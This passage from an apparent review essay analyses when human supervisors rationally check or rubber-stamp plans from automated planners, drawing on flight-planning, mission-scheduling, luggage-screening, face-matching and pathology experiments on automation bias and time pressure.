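If pL is less than 60c, even the first second of checking loses more than it saves, and the supervisor should approve the plan immediately. With p = 0.02 and L = 100, approving every plan unread leads to an average loss of 2.00 per plan. The best checking times are as follows.

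| Cost of delay per second | Best checking time | Bad plans caught | Average cost per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 72 seconds | 70% | 1.32 |
| 0.02 | 31 seconds | 40% | 1.81 |
| 0.03 | 6 seconds | 10% | 1.99 |
| 0.04 | none | 0% | 2.00 |

When the penalty for delay triples from 0.01 to 0.03, a perfectly rational supervisor goes from accepting 30 percent of bad plans to accepting 90 percent. A supervisor who kept up the 72-second check at the higher penalty would lose an average of 2.77 per plan, more than one who approved every plan unread. Anyone who counted only the bad plans accepted would diagnose severe automation bias. An experiment in which people accept more bad plans under a deadline therefore does not by itself show that the deadline made them irrational.

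The pessimists' most distinctive prediction is that people supervise a planner less well as it becomes more reliable. The formula also predicts a falling catch rate, even when the supervisor checks for the best length of time. With delay at 0.01 and one plan in ten bad, the best check lasts 169 seconds and catches 94 percent of bad plans. When only one plan in fifty is bad, it lasts 72 seconds and catches 70 percent. In both cases, six bad plans in every thousand get through. The supervisor catches a smaller share because there are fewer bad plans to find, and the benefit of the better planner is time saved on checking. Once fewer than six plans in a thousand are bad, checking is no longer worthwhile.

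### What the calculation leaves out

Supervisors seldom know p. If one plan in fifty is bad, a supervisor has about a 36 percent chance of seeing no bad plans among the first 50, and may never hear about the faults he or she misses. People can also trust automation too little. In a simulated warehouse task described in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the automation was right 75 percent of the time. Participants who were told it was 60 or 75 percent reliable underestimated it, while those who were told 90 percent judged it more accurately. Supervisors who underestimate a planner will check too much, and some field evidence suggests that people override optimizers too often.

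Uncertainty can also stop people from adjusting at all. Clarke and Hunt (2015) asked people to choose between preparing for two possible tasks and concentrating on one. It is best to prepare for both when the tasks are easy and to concentrate on one when they are hard. In experiments on spotting targets, throwing and memory, no participant switched strategy at the right point, and most did not respond to difficulty at all. But the published paper, *Failure of Intuition*, also reports a version without uncertainty, in which everyone switched at the best point. People may make this kind of trade-off well when they know the odds, but supervisors of planners usually do not know them.

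Failures also cluster in unusual situations. Suppose that 1 percent of plans are bad on ordinary days and 11 percent on stormy ones, and that one day in ten is stormy. The average is still 2 percent. If each second of delay does three times as much harm in a storm, a supervisor who goes by the average will spend six seconds on each stormy-day plan and catch 10 percent of the bad ones. The right check lasts 109 seconds and catches 84 percent. Even with the greater harm from delay, it is longer than the right check on an ordinary day, which lasts 31 seconds. This pattern is realistic for brittle planners. In more than half of the incidents that the British rail investigators analyzed, conditions on site had changed from those the safety plan assumed.

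The person who saves the time may also not be the one who bears the loss. In the formula, a supervisor who feels only a third of the loss checks for six seconds, the same as one for whom delay is three times as harmful. That is rational for the supervisor but bad for the passengers. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz ran six experiments on employees who knowingly leave AI output unchecked even when it contains systematic errors, and traced the behavior to a lack of accountability for monitoring.

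The pessimists' best objection is that the calculation also treats each plan separately, which ignores the practice supervisors get from checking. A supervisor could make the best choice on every plan and still become worse at the job. If lack of practice doubled the time a supervisor needed to find faults, the best check would last 61 seconds and catch only 40 percent of bad plans, and the average cost would rise from 1.32 to 1.81.

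Some poor monitoring is also involuntary. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, conclude from decades of research that vigilance declines quickly and that motivation often cannot prevent it. That is a reason not to blame supervisors, but it does not make their reliance sensible. A researcher could include such limits in the standard for rational behavior, as *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation* (2021) does by modeling drivers' divided attention as the best adaptation available to them. But with enough limits, a model can make any behavior optimal, and the claim that supervisors are rational becomes as hard to disprove as the claim that they are complacent.

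### How to tell reasonable reliance from bias

To separate the two, experimenters have to measure how much people check as well as what they accept, and compare that amount of checking with what would have been best for those people. They can fix p, and set L and c by paying participants for good plans and charging them for delay. They can estimate how quickly each participant finds faults by giving them plans to check for fixed periods. They should also ask how often participants think the planner is wrong. Someone who wrongly believes that only one plan in two hundred is bad, and so checks nothing, is acting sensibly on that belief. Better information would help that person, but not someone who knows the true rate and still skips worthwhile checks.

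The experimenters would then vary the stakes. A reasonable supervisor checks longer when faults are more common or more harmful, checks less when delay does more harm, and checks for the same time if both harms double. A supervisor who works from habit checks for the same time throughout. The clearest sign of bias is following the planner against evidence the supervisor has already read, since this saves no checking time. For example, a dispatcher might read and understand a pilot's report that the gap is closing but approve route A anyway.

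Skitka's experiment set no penalty for looking at a gauge or for neglecting the joystick, so it cannot show how much checking was right. Still, the students often failed to check the gauges even though they estimated that the aid would miss nearly one event in five, which is hard to reconcile with a purely rational account.

Most recent work on "appropriate reliance" does not run this test. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, all of which judge reliance by whether the advice turned out to be correct. Ten count how often participants accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. Another ten record each participant's own answer first, then measure how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who were right resist wrong advice. The other two look at whether the machine's influence helped or harmed the final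 decision. By the measure used in the first ten, the ideal supervisor in the table over-relies on 30 percent of bad plans when delay does little harm and 90 percent when it does a lot of harm.

Another problem is that 20 of the 22 experiments ask for the participant's own answer before showing the advice. This shows clearly what the advice changed, but by then the participant has already done the work that relying on the machine might have saved. A dispatcher who would need half an hour to devise a custom route has to decide whether to do that work at all, a choice these participants didn't have. Twenty of the studies also used novices. In favor of the rational account, Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth more to them, as with an email to their boss compared with a judgment about the tone of a tweet.

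Studies from 2026 still tend to define over-reliance by outcomes. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) is about when people check, but it defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect predictions. Reducing over-reliance in this sense is not enough. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports a randomized experiment with 400 participants in which each of three interventions reduced over-reliance in at least some versions, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. A supervisor who rejects more plans of every kind will accept fewer bad ones without getting any better at telling good plans from bad.

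Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a better measure. They look only at cases where person and machine disagree, and distinguish losses from following the machine too often or too rarely from losses from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a dispatcher and a planner disagree on 100 routes, and the planner is right about 80 of them. A dispatcher who follows the planner 80 times has the right overall level of reliance. But if 12 of those 80 routes are bad, the dispatcher has also rejected 12 good ones and chosen correctly only 76 times, compared with 80 if they had always followed the planner.

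Guo and colleagues applied their method to an earlier experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI system's help. The participants followed the system more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. Heavy reliance was reasonable there, although every wrong answer they accepted would count as over-reliance in a simple tally.

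This method still assumes that attention takes no effort for the ideal decision-maker, so it can show which advice to follow but not how long to spend checking it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) includes that effort by making verification a separate action with its own burden, and it compares each choice with that of an all-knowing judge. Because its decision-makers are simulated, the model cannot show whether real supervisors check as much as they should.

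## The case that the design of the planning tool decides the outcome

Some researchers who build and test planning tools think that whether a supervisor catches a bad plan depends largely on when the software offers it and what the supervisor has to do before accepting it. They think the debate between pessimists, who believe supervisors come to check too little, and their critics, who believe supervisors ration their attention sensibly, concentrates too much on the supervisor. If they are right, an airline that wanted its dispatchers to catch more bad routes would do better to change the software than to lecture the dispatchers.

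### One flight planner in three versions

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this idea on 30 airline pilots, who had to reroute flights around bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours. The researchers built three versions of a flight planner and assigned ten pilots at random to each. Every version displayed the current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map, and calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes for any route. The versions differed in where the routes came from:

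- Pilots with the sketching version drew their own routes by clicking on one navigational fix (a named point on the map) after another.
- Pilots with the asking version could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and have the computer find the shortest route within them.
- Pilots with the automatic version had both of those tools, but the computer also proposed a route as soon as each case began. By default it allowed no turbulence and no precipitation.

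After about 90 minutes of training, each pilot worked through the same four cases while thinking aloud. The table shows how many of the ten pilots made each choice.

| | Sketching | Asking | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the computer's route, which was reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: went north, the efficient direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: took the computer's eastern route, which was poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
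| Case 4: went north, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |

### What pilots noticed when they drew their own routes

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from the Portland area to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north of it. The computer's route saved fuel by turning back toward the destination early, which kept the aircraft close to the edge of the forecast storm. Nine of the ten pilots in each aided group took that route, compared with two of the ten sketchers (p < 0.004). Six sketchers stayed farther north.

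Layton and colleagues trace the difference to a single fix north of the storm. Pilots who were drawing a route had to decide there whether to continue east or turn south. They zoomed in to choose, and saw how near the southbound leg ran to the storm. Some then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved farther north than forecast. Most pilots who had a route from the computer looked at it on the national map, checked it for fuel and weather, and decided it was fine. All ten pilots who sketched their own routes displayed the jet routes, the airways that connect the fixes, but only five of the ten in the automatic group did.

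The researchers considered all these northern routes in Case 1 reasonable, so the case shows that the design changed what pilots thought about, but not that it led them into error. Pilots were randomly assigned to the versions, so greater caution in one group is unlikely to explain the results. Flying experience had no apparent effect.

The researchers had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty in the forecast, but they were surprised to see this happen in Case 1. They admitted that they had overlooked the uncertainty themselves, as the pilots with the automatic version did.

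### What the computer's search was good for

Drawing routes by hand had a disadvantage in Case 2. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, the storm looked smaller to the south, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern route had tailwinds. Four sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three of the sketchers had never displayed the winds. Of the 20 pilots who had a computer that could search for routes, 19 went north. The difference among the groups was statistically significant (p < 0.044).

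Seven of the ten pilots who could ask for a route did not display the winds either. Nine of the ten still went north because the computer's route did. People who think light checking is often reasonable could cite this case, since these pilots looked at less information than the sketchers and chose better routes.

### A poor suggestion between two storms

Case 3 closely resembles the example of route A. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer proposed an eastern route between two severe storm cells. It treated the forecast as certain, although summer thunderstorms in Texas are known to be volatile and the two cells could have merged. The default limits had excluded a better route to the west before the search began, but the computer would find it if a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation.

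One sketcher chose the eastern route, as did three pilots who could ask for a route and four who received it automatically. But these pilots were not approving a plan without looking at it. All 30 had looked at the radar, and nine of the ten in the automatic group had also worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five sketchers and three of the pilots who could ask (p < 0.022).

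Judging by their spoken comments, several pilots in the automatic group noted the computer's eastern route and then worked out a western one. They rejected the western route because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. They noticed no other option, so they went back to the eastern route without asking what would happen there if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

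Psychologists call this strategy elimination by aspects, discarding an option because of one bad feature instead of weighing it as a whole. It can mislead people even when no computer is involved. The sketcher who chose the eastern route built it one leg at a time, picking at each fix the next leg that stayed clearer of the nearest storm. Those decisions took him between the two severe cells. He too said later that the western route was clearly better.

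In Case 4, a single storm near Dallas lay on the route of a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. The northern detour was shorter, but the storm was drifting in that direction, and pilots usually pass a storm on the upwind side. Going south took three more minutes and 368 pounds more fuel, about 2 percent. Ten of the 30 pilots thought the extra margin was worth it. Slightly more pilots went north in the automatic group than in the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The design may have mattered less in this case because there were far fewer possible routes.

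### Why "overreliance" explains too little

Layton and colleagues dismiss "overreliant" and "overtrusting" as "rather shallow labels" for the pilots with the automatic version, because the labels don't show a designer what to change. They prefer to describe a sequence of events. In Case 1, the sketching version made pilots plan one leg at a time. They had to zoom in to plan the northern leg, and the close-up made them think about the forecast. A designer could use that account to have the computer open the same close-up before a pilot accepts its route.

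They are just as critical of the common advice to limit automation so that people stay involved. The sketchers were fully involved, yet one of them still chose the poor eastern route. Another went all the way around the eastern side of the storms, burning 24 percent more fuel than on the more reasonable western route.

Parasuraman and Manzey could accept most of this, since in their terms the pilots in Case 3 read the evidence and gave it the wrong weight. The two accounts differ more over how to reduce the bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's doubts about training make automation bias sound like a fixed weakness in people. But if the way a tool presents its plan produces much of the bias, changing the presentation should remove much of it.

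### How much the pilot experiment proves

Case 3 is the only one in which pilots accepted a bad plan from the computer, and its numbers are small. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan, which means four pilots compared with one. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p of about 0.30. If the design made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about three experiments out of ten. Combining the two aided groups gives 7 pilots out of 20 compared with 1 out of 10, with p of about 0.21.

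The result doesn't count against the theory either, because the experiment was too small to test it. If the true rates were 40 percent with automatic suggestions and 10 percent without, researchers with ten pilots in each group would have only about a 15 percent chance of getting a statistically significant result. They would need nearly 40 pilots in each group to raise that chance to 80 percent.

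The experiment is also weaker evidence about timing than it seems. In Case 1, nine out of ten pilots took the computer's route whether it appeared automatically or only when they asked for it. In Case 3, four out of ten took it when it appeared automatically and three out of ten when they had to ask. The sketchers may have differed because they built their routes piece by piece, rather than because they saw no early suggestion. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to show the same route to some pilots before they made their own plan and to others afterwards.

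Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, whose job is closer to that of today's supervisors. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, considered the pilots and dispatchers together and concluded that a suggestion that comes early in a person's own thinking can change how that person understands the situation and compares the options. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them to make a poor decision. Companies often keep a person in the loop to catch the errors of brittle software, but this evidence suggests that the software can make the person less able to catch them.

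### Software that criticizes the supervisor's plan

One remedy is to reverse the order, so that the person makes a plan and the computer comments on it. Programs that do this, called critiquing systems, point out possible problems in a partial or finished solution. They can be useful even if they cover only part of the subject, because they don't have to produce a complete solution themselves.

In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested such a system on medical technologists identifying antibodies in blood samples. Those who used it misdiagnosed significantly fewer of the four cases than those who worked without support (p < 0.000005). This is much stronger statistical evidence than Case 3 provides, but the study compared the system only with no support, so it cannot show whether criticism works better than a recommendation.

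A critiquing system can also have the same flaws as the planner. Suppose the software treats the forecast as certain. It will flag route A as 8 points better if a dispatcher drafts route B, around the storms, and will flag nothing if the dispatcher drafts route A. The dispatcher has some protection because they have already compared the routes and may remember why they avoided the gap.

The obvious drawback is that drafting takes time. Devising a custom route by hand could take half an hour or more, and drafting a schedule for 30 vehicles could take much longer. A dispatcher could start from a standard route instead. Flyways works somewhat like this. According to Aerospace America, it alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they are planning a route. The alert still offers a finished alternative, but the dispatcher sees it after starting to think about the flight.

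Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, point out that making people decide before they see a recommendation can be effective, but that people dislike it and get no help while they are deciding. They tested giving help earlier with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose an alternative airport in an emergency. One version of their tool recommended up to three airports once the emergency began. Another gave no recommendations, but throughout the normal part of the flight it highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway. A third combined the two, and a fourth had no AI.

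Zhang and colleagues wanted pilots to reason forward from the facts to a choice, instead of backward from a recommendation to reasons for accepting it. Continuous hints helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and pilots decided faster when the tool combined hints with recommendations. The researchers had also predicted that hints would reduce overreliance, but they emphasize the benefits to reasoning, speed and pilots' acceptance of the tool. They add that various interruptions can disrupt forward reasoning even with the hints.

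### Offering several plans

Layton and colleagues also suggested that the computer find the best route in each direction and let the pilot choose. To decide between a northern and a southern route, a pilot would have to look at the weather around both. The computer could also warn the pilot when a route passed too close to a developing storm, or leave such routes out of its suggestions. They cautioned that people might fixate on the computer's options and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them were poor.

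*Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017) reports an FAA experiment that compared a tool recommending one route with a tool recommending three. Sixteen novices rerouted simulated flights around storms and had four minutes for every five flights. Each flight had six possible routes, which a formula scored for weather, congestion and delay. The tool's recommendations usually included the best route in the reliable condition and never did in the unreliable one.

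Participants scored higher with one recommendation than with three when the tool was reliable (p = 0.039), but the number of recommendations made no significant difference when it was unreliable (p = 0.264). Woroch and colleagues conclude that three recommendations improved performance when the tool was unreliable, but their test does not support this. Participants also rated the tool more highly when it gave one recommendation, so a design that makes people compare plans may be less popular even where it is safer.

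This did not quite test what Layton and colleagues proposed. The unreliable tool offered its second, third and fourth best routes, or worse ones, and the researchers did not choose them to represent different directions. A fairer test would include at least one good route that the software had underrated, which might prompt the supervisor to ask why that route scored badly.

Skywise (2026) advertises a commercial flight planning tool that fully calculates several routes and lets dispatchers sort them in a table by attributes such as fuel burn and distance. Full calculation saves dispatchers from comparing rough estimates, but the table would not warn them about route A unless one of its columns accounted for possible forecast errors.

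### Letting the supervisor set the priorities

A supervisor can also shape the plan before the search starts. *Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes a scheduler for an aircraft carrier's deck, where planes, ground vehicles and crew share a small and dangerous space. When a catapult breaks down or a plane springs a fuel leak, someone has to revise the schedule quickly. The supervisor decides when to ask for a new plan, and the display marks the time by which a leaking plane needs one.

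The supervisor first ranks four groups by importance: aircraft in the air, aircraft on deck, crew working on deck, and support vehicles. They drag each group to one of five levels, and groups may share a level. The software converts the ranking into the weights of its objective function. Ryan and colleagues chose rankings because people judge relative importance better than absolute amounts, and because a naval officer may not know what an objective function is.

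The supervisor can then mark individual aircraft as priorities and drag their tasks to earlier or later times. The optimizer treats these requests as soft constraints, and fuel limits and task order as hard ones.

When the new schedule is ready, each aircraft's current timeline appears directly above its proposed one. Two more timelines compare the use of the catapults and the landing strip. A diamond in the corner of the screen has a colored triangle for each of the four groups. A small green triangle means the group would do better under the new schedule, and a large red one means it would do worse. The supervisor can see at a glance when a schedule helps the aircraft at the expense of the crew. The new schedule takes effect only if the supervisor accepts it.

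This design reveals much more about trade-offs than a single score would, but the conversion from ranks to weights can still hide some of them. Suppose the supervisor ranks aircraft in the air above aircraft on deck, and the planner has two possible schedules:

| | Delay in the air | Delay on deck | Score with weights 2 and 1 | Score with weights 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule X | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 50 | 60 |
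| Schedule Y | 16 minutes | 14 minutes | 46 | 62 |

A lower score is better, so the planner returns Y with the first pair of weights and X with the second. Both pairs fit the supervisor's ranking of which group matters more, so the programmer decided how much more by choosing the weights.

The display also shows little about the planner's search, because it compares the new schedule with the old one and not with the alternatives that the planner rejected. A proposal could look good only because the old schedule had become unworkable. The display doesn't show the planner's assumptions either. In early trials, the planner treated a catapult as permanently out of use when a crew member had only stepped too close to it for a moment. A supervisor might notice an idle catapult on the timeline but would have to guess the reason.

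Naval personnel saw demonstrations of the scheduler, but Ryan and colleagues had not yet run a full usability study. Their comparison of the optimizer with expert rules of thumb had mixed results, and it cannot show whether the display helps anyone reject a bad schedule. Other designers try to make the planner less opaque by having it explain its choices, which has also had mixed results in experiments.

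### How often to interrupt the supervisor

Even a well-presented plan takes time to judge, so the number of plans matters too. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) had people supervise a simulated team of unmanned vehicles while software assigned tasks and planned routes. The software prompted the supervisors to consider new plans at one of three rates.

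The follow-up study *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* found that more frequent prompts increased workload and worsened overall performance. The software could respond to events sooner, but people had to deal with every prompt. If comparing two plans takes 20 seconds, prompts every two minutes take up a sixth of the supervisor's time, and prompts every 30 seconds take up two-thirds.

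Poor performance was also associated with disagreement about when a new plan was worth considering. Supervisors may have done badly because they ignored useful prompts, or those who were already struggling may have had no time to respond.

Letting supervisors choose the rate is a partial solution, because the initial setting can still influence their choices. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) found that most people adjusted the rate when they could, but the rate they started with influenced the ones they chose for the rest of the session. The default turbulence limits in the flight planner also affected the outcome, even though supervisors could change them.

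### Objections to relying on design

The most serious objection is that good design depends on foresight, which the designers of a brittle planner lacked. Layton and colleagues acknowledge that if designers knew which situations their software would mishandle, they could fix the software. In *Making Brittle Technologies Useful*, Rayo, Smith and colleagues (2017) argue that designing around people matters most in anomalous situations, but those are also the hardest to anticipate. Some features, however, don't depend on knowing what will go wrong. If a tool requires a pilot to look closely at each leg of a route, the pilot might notice a storm, a closed airspace or something nobody had thought of.

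Small changes to a display may also do very little. Skitka's students followed just as many wrong instructions when the word "Verify" appeared beside each one. The changes that altered behavior in the pilot experiment changed the task itself. Pilots had to choose a route's legs in order to draw it, whereas they could ignore a reminder and still accept a route.

These experiments also don't show whether the benefits last. The pilots spent about an hour and a half on four cases, and novelty alone may have kept them alert for that long. Mitchell and colleagues worry about approval fatigue, and would expect supervisors to start clicking through a close-up or a comparison screen without studying it once it became routine. An airline could test this by randomly assigning dispatchers to different versions of the same planner, including a few bad routes in training sessions, and checking whether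 the groups still differed a year later.

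## Whether time pressure makes supervisors accept worse plans

People under time pressure often rely on automation more, but few studies have shown that they follow its wrong advice more often, and few of the experiments have involved plans. This evidence only partly supports pessimists, who expect supervisors to accept more bad plans as deadlines shorten and expect time pressure to harm supervisors more than it harms people who plan by hand.

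### What a deadline can change

A dispatcher who usually has ten minutes to settle a route might have only two on a stormy afternoon. The dispatcher might then ask the planner for routes more often, spend less time on the forecast before approving one, and approve more bad routes. The mistakes might also be more serious, because a dispatcher with ten minutes would at least have caught the worst routes. Researchers measure these four effects separately, as how often people use the automation, how much they check, how often they accept wrong advice and how large their errors are. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

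More use of a planner is therefore not the same as more bias, and it can be the right response to a deadline. Imagine a planner that produces 8 bad routes in every 100, and suppose that this many bad routes reach the aircraft:

| | Planning by hand | Supervising the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes per route | 5 in 100 | 3 in 100 |
| Two minutes per route | 20 in 100 | 7 in 100 |

The hurried supervisor accepts seven of the planner's eight bad routes instead of three, an increase of four. Hurry adds 15 bad routes when people plan by hand. A researcher who counted only the supervisor's routes would miss this comparison and conclude that the deadline had more than doubled automation bias. To test the pessimists' claim, researchers need to count bad routes with and without time pressure, both when people supervise and when they plan by hand, but many experiments leave out manual planning.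 Accepting more plans under time pressure can also be rational, as the earlier calculation of checking time showed.

### How people cope with a deadline

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, summarize earlier research on how people cope with time pressure. People work faster, but they rely less on speed alone as the deadline gets tighter. They also give some information more attention than the rest, tending to drop what they consider least important first, or they ignore some of it altogether. They may also stick to one familiar way of solving a problem even if a better one is available.

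Under time pressure, a dispatcher might read the forecast faster, check fuel but not turbulence, skip the list of airspace closures, or file the standard route out of habit. The dispatcher could also save time by accepting whatever the planner proposes. But people who are used to planning by hand may fall back on that instead of using the planner.

Participants in an airport security experiment used several of these methods. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices five or ten seconds to decide whether an X-ray image of a bag contained a gun or a knife. Participants uncovered the image bit by bit with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it they searched. Those with five seconds uncovered about 30 percent more of the image per second and gave up sooner on bags that contained no weapon. Accuracy was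 83.7 percent with five seconds and 90.4 percent with ten.

The hurried participants also did better where they expected to find a weapon. In 70 percent of the bags with a weapon, it was in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds, participants found weapons equally well everywhere, but with five they were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in the usual quarter. Concentrating on the likeliest place is sensible when time is short, but a dispatcher who supervises a brittle planner and checks only the usual trouble spots may miss the faults that matter most.

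### A strike plan with ninety seconds left

Boussemart and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that put people under a deadline while they worked with a planner. Participants had to assign Tomahawk cruise missiles, carried on several ships, to missions. Each mission had two hard constraints, the type of warhead and the navigation equipment. Participants also had to favor high-priority missions, missiles more likely to hit the target, and ships due back in port soon. There were more missions than missiles.

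Participants could match missiles to missions by hand or have a planner do it. The planner used a rule of thumb based on the hard constraints and only a few other criteria. Its plans never broke a hard constraint but usually weren't the best available, and the researchers told participants so during training.

Eighteen people took part, mostly MIT students, but software faults left data from only 16. They earned $10 for the hour, and the best performer also won a $60 gift certificate. Each person planned two strikes, in random order. In the calm scenario they had five minutes, which earlier trials had shown to be comfortable. The other scenario began the same way, but after three and a half minutes new orders reversed the mission priorities, leaving participants a minute and a half to revise the plan.

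Participants called the planner more in the scenario with the reversal. The researchers grouped the attempts by whether the participant called it never, once, or at least twice, and found that the odds of being in a higher group doubled in that scenario (95 percent interval 1.16 to 3.42, p = 0.01). If half the participants had called the planner at least once in the calm scenario, doubling the odds would raise that share to two-thirds.

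The quality of the plans did not differ significantly. The deadline may have been too mild to do harm, or the planner may have made up for the harm. With only 16 participants, the experiment could also have missed a real difference. The researchers also looked for a change in strategy, but time pressure had no significant effect on how often participants used three common sequences of actions, such as choosing a criterion, calling the planner and evaluating the result. Together, these sequences made up about 85 percent of what participants did.

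Even the extra calls are hard to interpret, because the new orders made much of the first plan obsolete and so gave participants a second problem to solve, which those in the calm scenario didn't have. People with plenty of time might also call the planner again after such a change. Boussemart and colleagues found similar numbers of calls in both scenarios during the first three and a half minutes. This makes it unlikely that one scenario was harder from the start, but it doesn't separate the effect of the deadline from that of the new orders. A test of that would give some participants the new orders and another five minutes to respond.

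The study also can't show whether hurried people accept bad advice, because the researchers didn't plant any. Relying on the algorithm seems to have helped some participants. The highest score under pressure came from someone who considered the algorithm good enough, ran it after the new orders arrived, and then reassigned two missiles. Other participants refused to use an unfamiliar algorithm that the researchers had described as suboptimal, because they thought they could do better by hand. Their performance appeared to suffer most when the priorities changed.

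Several participants said afterwards that they should have called the planner but had been under too much pressure to think of it. For them, the deadline led to too little reliance on the planner. More training might have prevented this. Participants did better in their second scenario than in their first, which suggests they were still learning, and naval strike planners would have far more practice.

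### Approving what the aircraft proposes to do

Airline pilots face a version of the approval problem when automation needs their consent to carry out an action it proposes. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested 30 Boeing 757 pilots on eight simulated descents. Each descent contained a conflict involving instructions from air traffic control. Either the instructions had incompatible goals, or they were sound but the aircraft's automation carried them out inappropriately. The researchers varied time pressure, the type of conflict and the design of the display.

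Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation from doing the wrong thing. They did worst when the fault was in how the automation carried out the instruction. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, adds that pilots were most likely to miss these conflicts when the automation did more than they expected. A pilot who checks that the aircraft will do what air traffic control asked may not think to check whether it will also do something else.

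This is the best evidence that hurried supervisors accept more bad proposals, because the pilots were experienced and had to judge a course of action without being able to read the answer off a single instrument. But both the hurried and the unhurried pilots had the automation. People who worked out the descent by hand might also have missed more conflicts when hurried, so the result doesn't show that automation made the pilots more vulnerable to time pressure. It does mean that an airline should not expect pilots to catch as many errors when they consent to a proposal in a busy descent as in a quiet one.

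### Bags, faces and tissue samples

Other experiments that vary the deadline use quicker judgments, so researchers can collect many more answers from each person. Rieger and colleagues gave their luggage screeners an automated aid for half of the bags, which indicated whether a bag contained a weapon and was right 85 percent of the time. Hurried participants did not depend on the aid more than others did. Whatever the deadline, people were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3 percent) than without it (88.3 percent). They also searched less of a bag with no weapon when they had the aid, but the deadline did not significantly increase that reduction.

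Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants said whether both photographs showed the same person, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

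Participants changed their answers on 17.7 percent of trials when they saw the faces for two seconds and on 14.8 percent when they saw them for ten. Part of this difference occurs because people who see the faces for less time make more mistakes, so they disagree with an accurate system more often. Someone who gives way in 40 percent of disagreements would change 14 answers per 100 pairs if they disagreed with the system on 35, and 16 if they disagreed on 40, without being any readier to give way.

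The system's advice improved participants' scores more when they had two seconds than when they had ten (p = 0.005). On average, they scored 65.3 percent before they saw the system's answer and 78.9 percent afterwards. They would have scored 92.3 percent by agreeing with the system every time, so on the whole they relied on it too little.

Wrong advice from the system made people less accurate, but the deadline did not significantly change the size of this effect (p = 0.290). This is weak evidence that time pressure is harmless, because the system made only two errors at each viewing time. On the pairs it got wrong, accuracy fell by 44 percent of its initial level with two seconds of viewing, 45 percent with five and 31 percent with ten, which is roughly the pattern expected if time pressure makes wrong advice more harmful.

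In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

The researchers counted a case of automation bias when an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong estimate after seeing wrong advice. An estimate was right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the share of tumor cells that one type of DNA test requires. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7 percent each. That figure understates how often wrong advice misled experts, because the advice was right for many of the 280 estimates. But some experts might have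 switched on a second look even without advice.

The experts' final estimates were wrong by an average of 27.8 percentage points in the 19 cases with the countdown, compared with 19.4 in the 19 cases without it. But estimates varied widely within each group, and a simple t-test on the published averages gives p of about 0.19, so the difference could well be due to chance. A larger error also isn't always more harmful. If a sample has too few tumor cells for the DNA test, overestimating by 10 points can lead to the same unreliable test as overestimating by 30.

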